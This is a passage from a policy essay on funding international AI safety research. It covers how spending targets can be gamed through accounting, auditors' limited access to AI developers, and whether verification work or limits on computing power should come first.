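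But the two calls from 2023 differ on what counts. Research on removing bias from hiring software is "ethical use", so it would count toward the first target but perhaps not the second. Neither published call included an accounting standard for its fraction.

The Dialogues' third meeting, in Venice in 2024, addressed why governments should fund safety research. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for independent research on ways to verify safety claims. In economics, a public good benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing. Companies will therefore supply too little safety research, which gives governments a reason to fund it, but governments also have an incentive to free ride on each other's funding.

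Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said many governments, including China's, had used the Dialogues' statements as a reference when making policy, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). No government appears to have adopted the one-third target.

### Meeting the target without new work

The company that spends 90 of its 900 on safety could raise that share to one third in at least four ways, only two of which involve more safety research.

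| Method | Counted as safety | Counted as AI research | New safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move money from other research | 300 | 900 | 210 |
| Add new money | 405 | 1,215 | 315 |
| Relabel existing projects | 300 | 900 | 0 |
| Count less as AI research | 90 | 270 | 0 |

Relabelling would be easy because a lot of ordinary development can plausibly be called safety work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that score well. This makes a chatbot less likely to give harmful advice and more useful to customers. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as an example of safety research that improves performance. If the company already spends 120 on such training, 60 on protecting its products from hackers and 30 on catching wrong answers, it can add all 210 to its safety total without hiring anybody.

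The last method shrinks the denominator. A company could classify its largest training runs as production instead of research. If that reduced the research budget from 900 to 270, the original 90 would meet the target. A target expressed as a share doesn't need a baseline year, but someone still has to define the total, and leaving that to each company would repeat the problem with Mission Innovation's self-chosen baselines.

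Governments could close some of these gaps by fixing the definitions before the first report and requiring companies to recalculate earlier years whenever the definitions change. Companies could list separately any work that serves both safety and sales, so that readers can choose whether to count it. An accounting definition is also a protocol in Bucknall and colleagues' sense, and it reveals no secrets, so the United States and China could probably agree on one.

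The definition is hard to apply. To tell whether a project is really about safety, an auditor has to know what the researchers are doing, and a list of a company's projects shows competitors what the company plans to do.

### What an auditor can see

The United Nations' brief on the verification of frontier AI (2025) states that companies' own reports do not replace outside oversight. In the most thorough outside look at a leading developer so far, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. An auditor of safety spending would need similar records.

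METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason: the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it, so readers know that evidence is missing even though they can't judge it themselves. Auditors of a spending pledge should have at least the same right.

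Unlike METR, Congress can issue subpoenas, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic for the full report. That might satisfy the US government, but the Chinese government would still have to take an American auditor's word for the result, just as Americans would have to trust a Chinese auditor. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over chips, talent and military uses leaves any US–China discussion of AI safety open to suspicion about intent and access.

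Access is hard to arrange even within one country. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #82*, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, which were already on sale.

Better access does not guarantee agreement either. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A dispute about whether a project counts as safety research would be at least as hard to settle.

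### How AI research differs from energy research

The governments that promised to double energy research were promising public money, though some had to get it from a reluctant legislature. Companies do the leading AI research, so a government that promised one third for safety research would mostly be promising their money. It would need a law, conditions on public contracts or voluntary commitments to deliver it. Voluntary commitments have a mixed record, as the companies' Seoul promises showed.

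Leaks also have different consequences in clean energy and AI. If one country's researchers find a cheaper way to make solar panels and everyone copies it, the climate benefits. Anthropic's redactions show that an AI developer may think that even describing how fast it is improving would help competitors. Safety results would often be harmless to share, but the people deciding what to release will be unsure about some of them and have good reason to withhold those.

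AI progress may also outpace multi-year spending pledges. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, as Lorica reports. A five-year pledge would cover ten years' worth of earlier progress at twice the pace, or seven at 1.4 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, in which case a spending target might be out of date before the first annual report.

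The acceleration could also help safety researchers if they have enough computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. If safety research follows the same pattern and AI assistants multiply its labour by ten, output rises only about 3.5-fold, because researchers must wait for computers to test their ideas. If computing power also increases tenfold, so does output. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the extra computing power.

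On this model, a pledge to fund only salaries would produce much less research than one that also funded computers. But computers would also be the hardest resource for rivals to share safely.

A new AI safeguard could spread much faster than a new kind of power station because software is easy to copy. Dong writes that stronger safeguards need not weaken a model's general abilities. Developers have good reason to adopt the ones that don't. But if a safeguard delays a product by six months, each developer would prefer to let the others adopt it first, as with carbon capture.

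### Joint laboratories and funds

Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international computing cluster for safety research, which would spread costs as CERN does. The partners could also use it to test verification tools, because they would have to convince each other that nobody was misusing the machines. But Bucknall and colleagues consider infrastructure one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on, since a cluster that can run large safety experiments can also develop harmful systems.

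An alliance avoids that problem by excluding the rival. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies as one of four possible institutions. Members could share more with each other, but their work would not make Chinese systems safer unless the members published it.

For the United States and China, the old Clean Energy Research Center may be a more useful model than CERN. As at the center, each country could fund its own part of a small programme on verification, which would use open tools and no shared computing cluster. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed something close to a first step, in which Washington would use its talks with China to prepare verification measures and national AI institutes would build the technical capacity together.

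### Limits first or measurement first

The main argument for starting with limits is that they give researchers more time. The Center for American Progress, another American think tank, argues that efforts to control AI most need "not semiconductors, energy, or capital, but rather time". Suppose a method for controlling very capable systems needs four years of experiments, and such systems are two years away. More money might reduce the four years to three, but some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A limit that delayed the systems by two years would leave enough time to finish the experiments.

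People who hold this view also worry that joint research could become a substitute for a limit, much as the Asia-Pacific Partnership gave two of its founders an alternative to Kyoto. Tadepalli's results point to a limit on the computing power companies use for research, which would slow the acceleration if computing power explains much of it.

The opposing argument is that no government will accept a limit it can't check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification tools would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that many possible agreements look verifiable, though some would first need major investment. If that is right, governments that wait for an agreement before funding the tools will get them years too late.

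Measurement can also go on indefinitely without leading to a limit. The institutes have been improving their joint tests since 2024, but the risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul have still not appeared. Testers can't easily judge whether a measurement is accurate enough until somebody has proposed a threshold.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is entirely about setting a limit, yet its staged plan has the United States, China and other countries investing in shared research infrastructure before they reach a formal agreement.

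The nuclear precedent also combined a political commitment with shared technical work. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until 1990, partly because the United States doubted it could measure Soviet tests accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control. The treaty's limit, though not yet ratified, gave the scientists a threshold to measure against, and their measurements helped bring the treaty into force.

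The United States and China could follow the same order with AI, naming a provisional limit on the computing power used in a training run and working out together how to measure that power before the limit binds either of them. But while a kilotonne figure measures the explosion itself, computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it gets rougher as developers learn to do more with the same chips.
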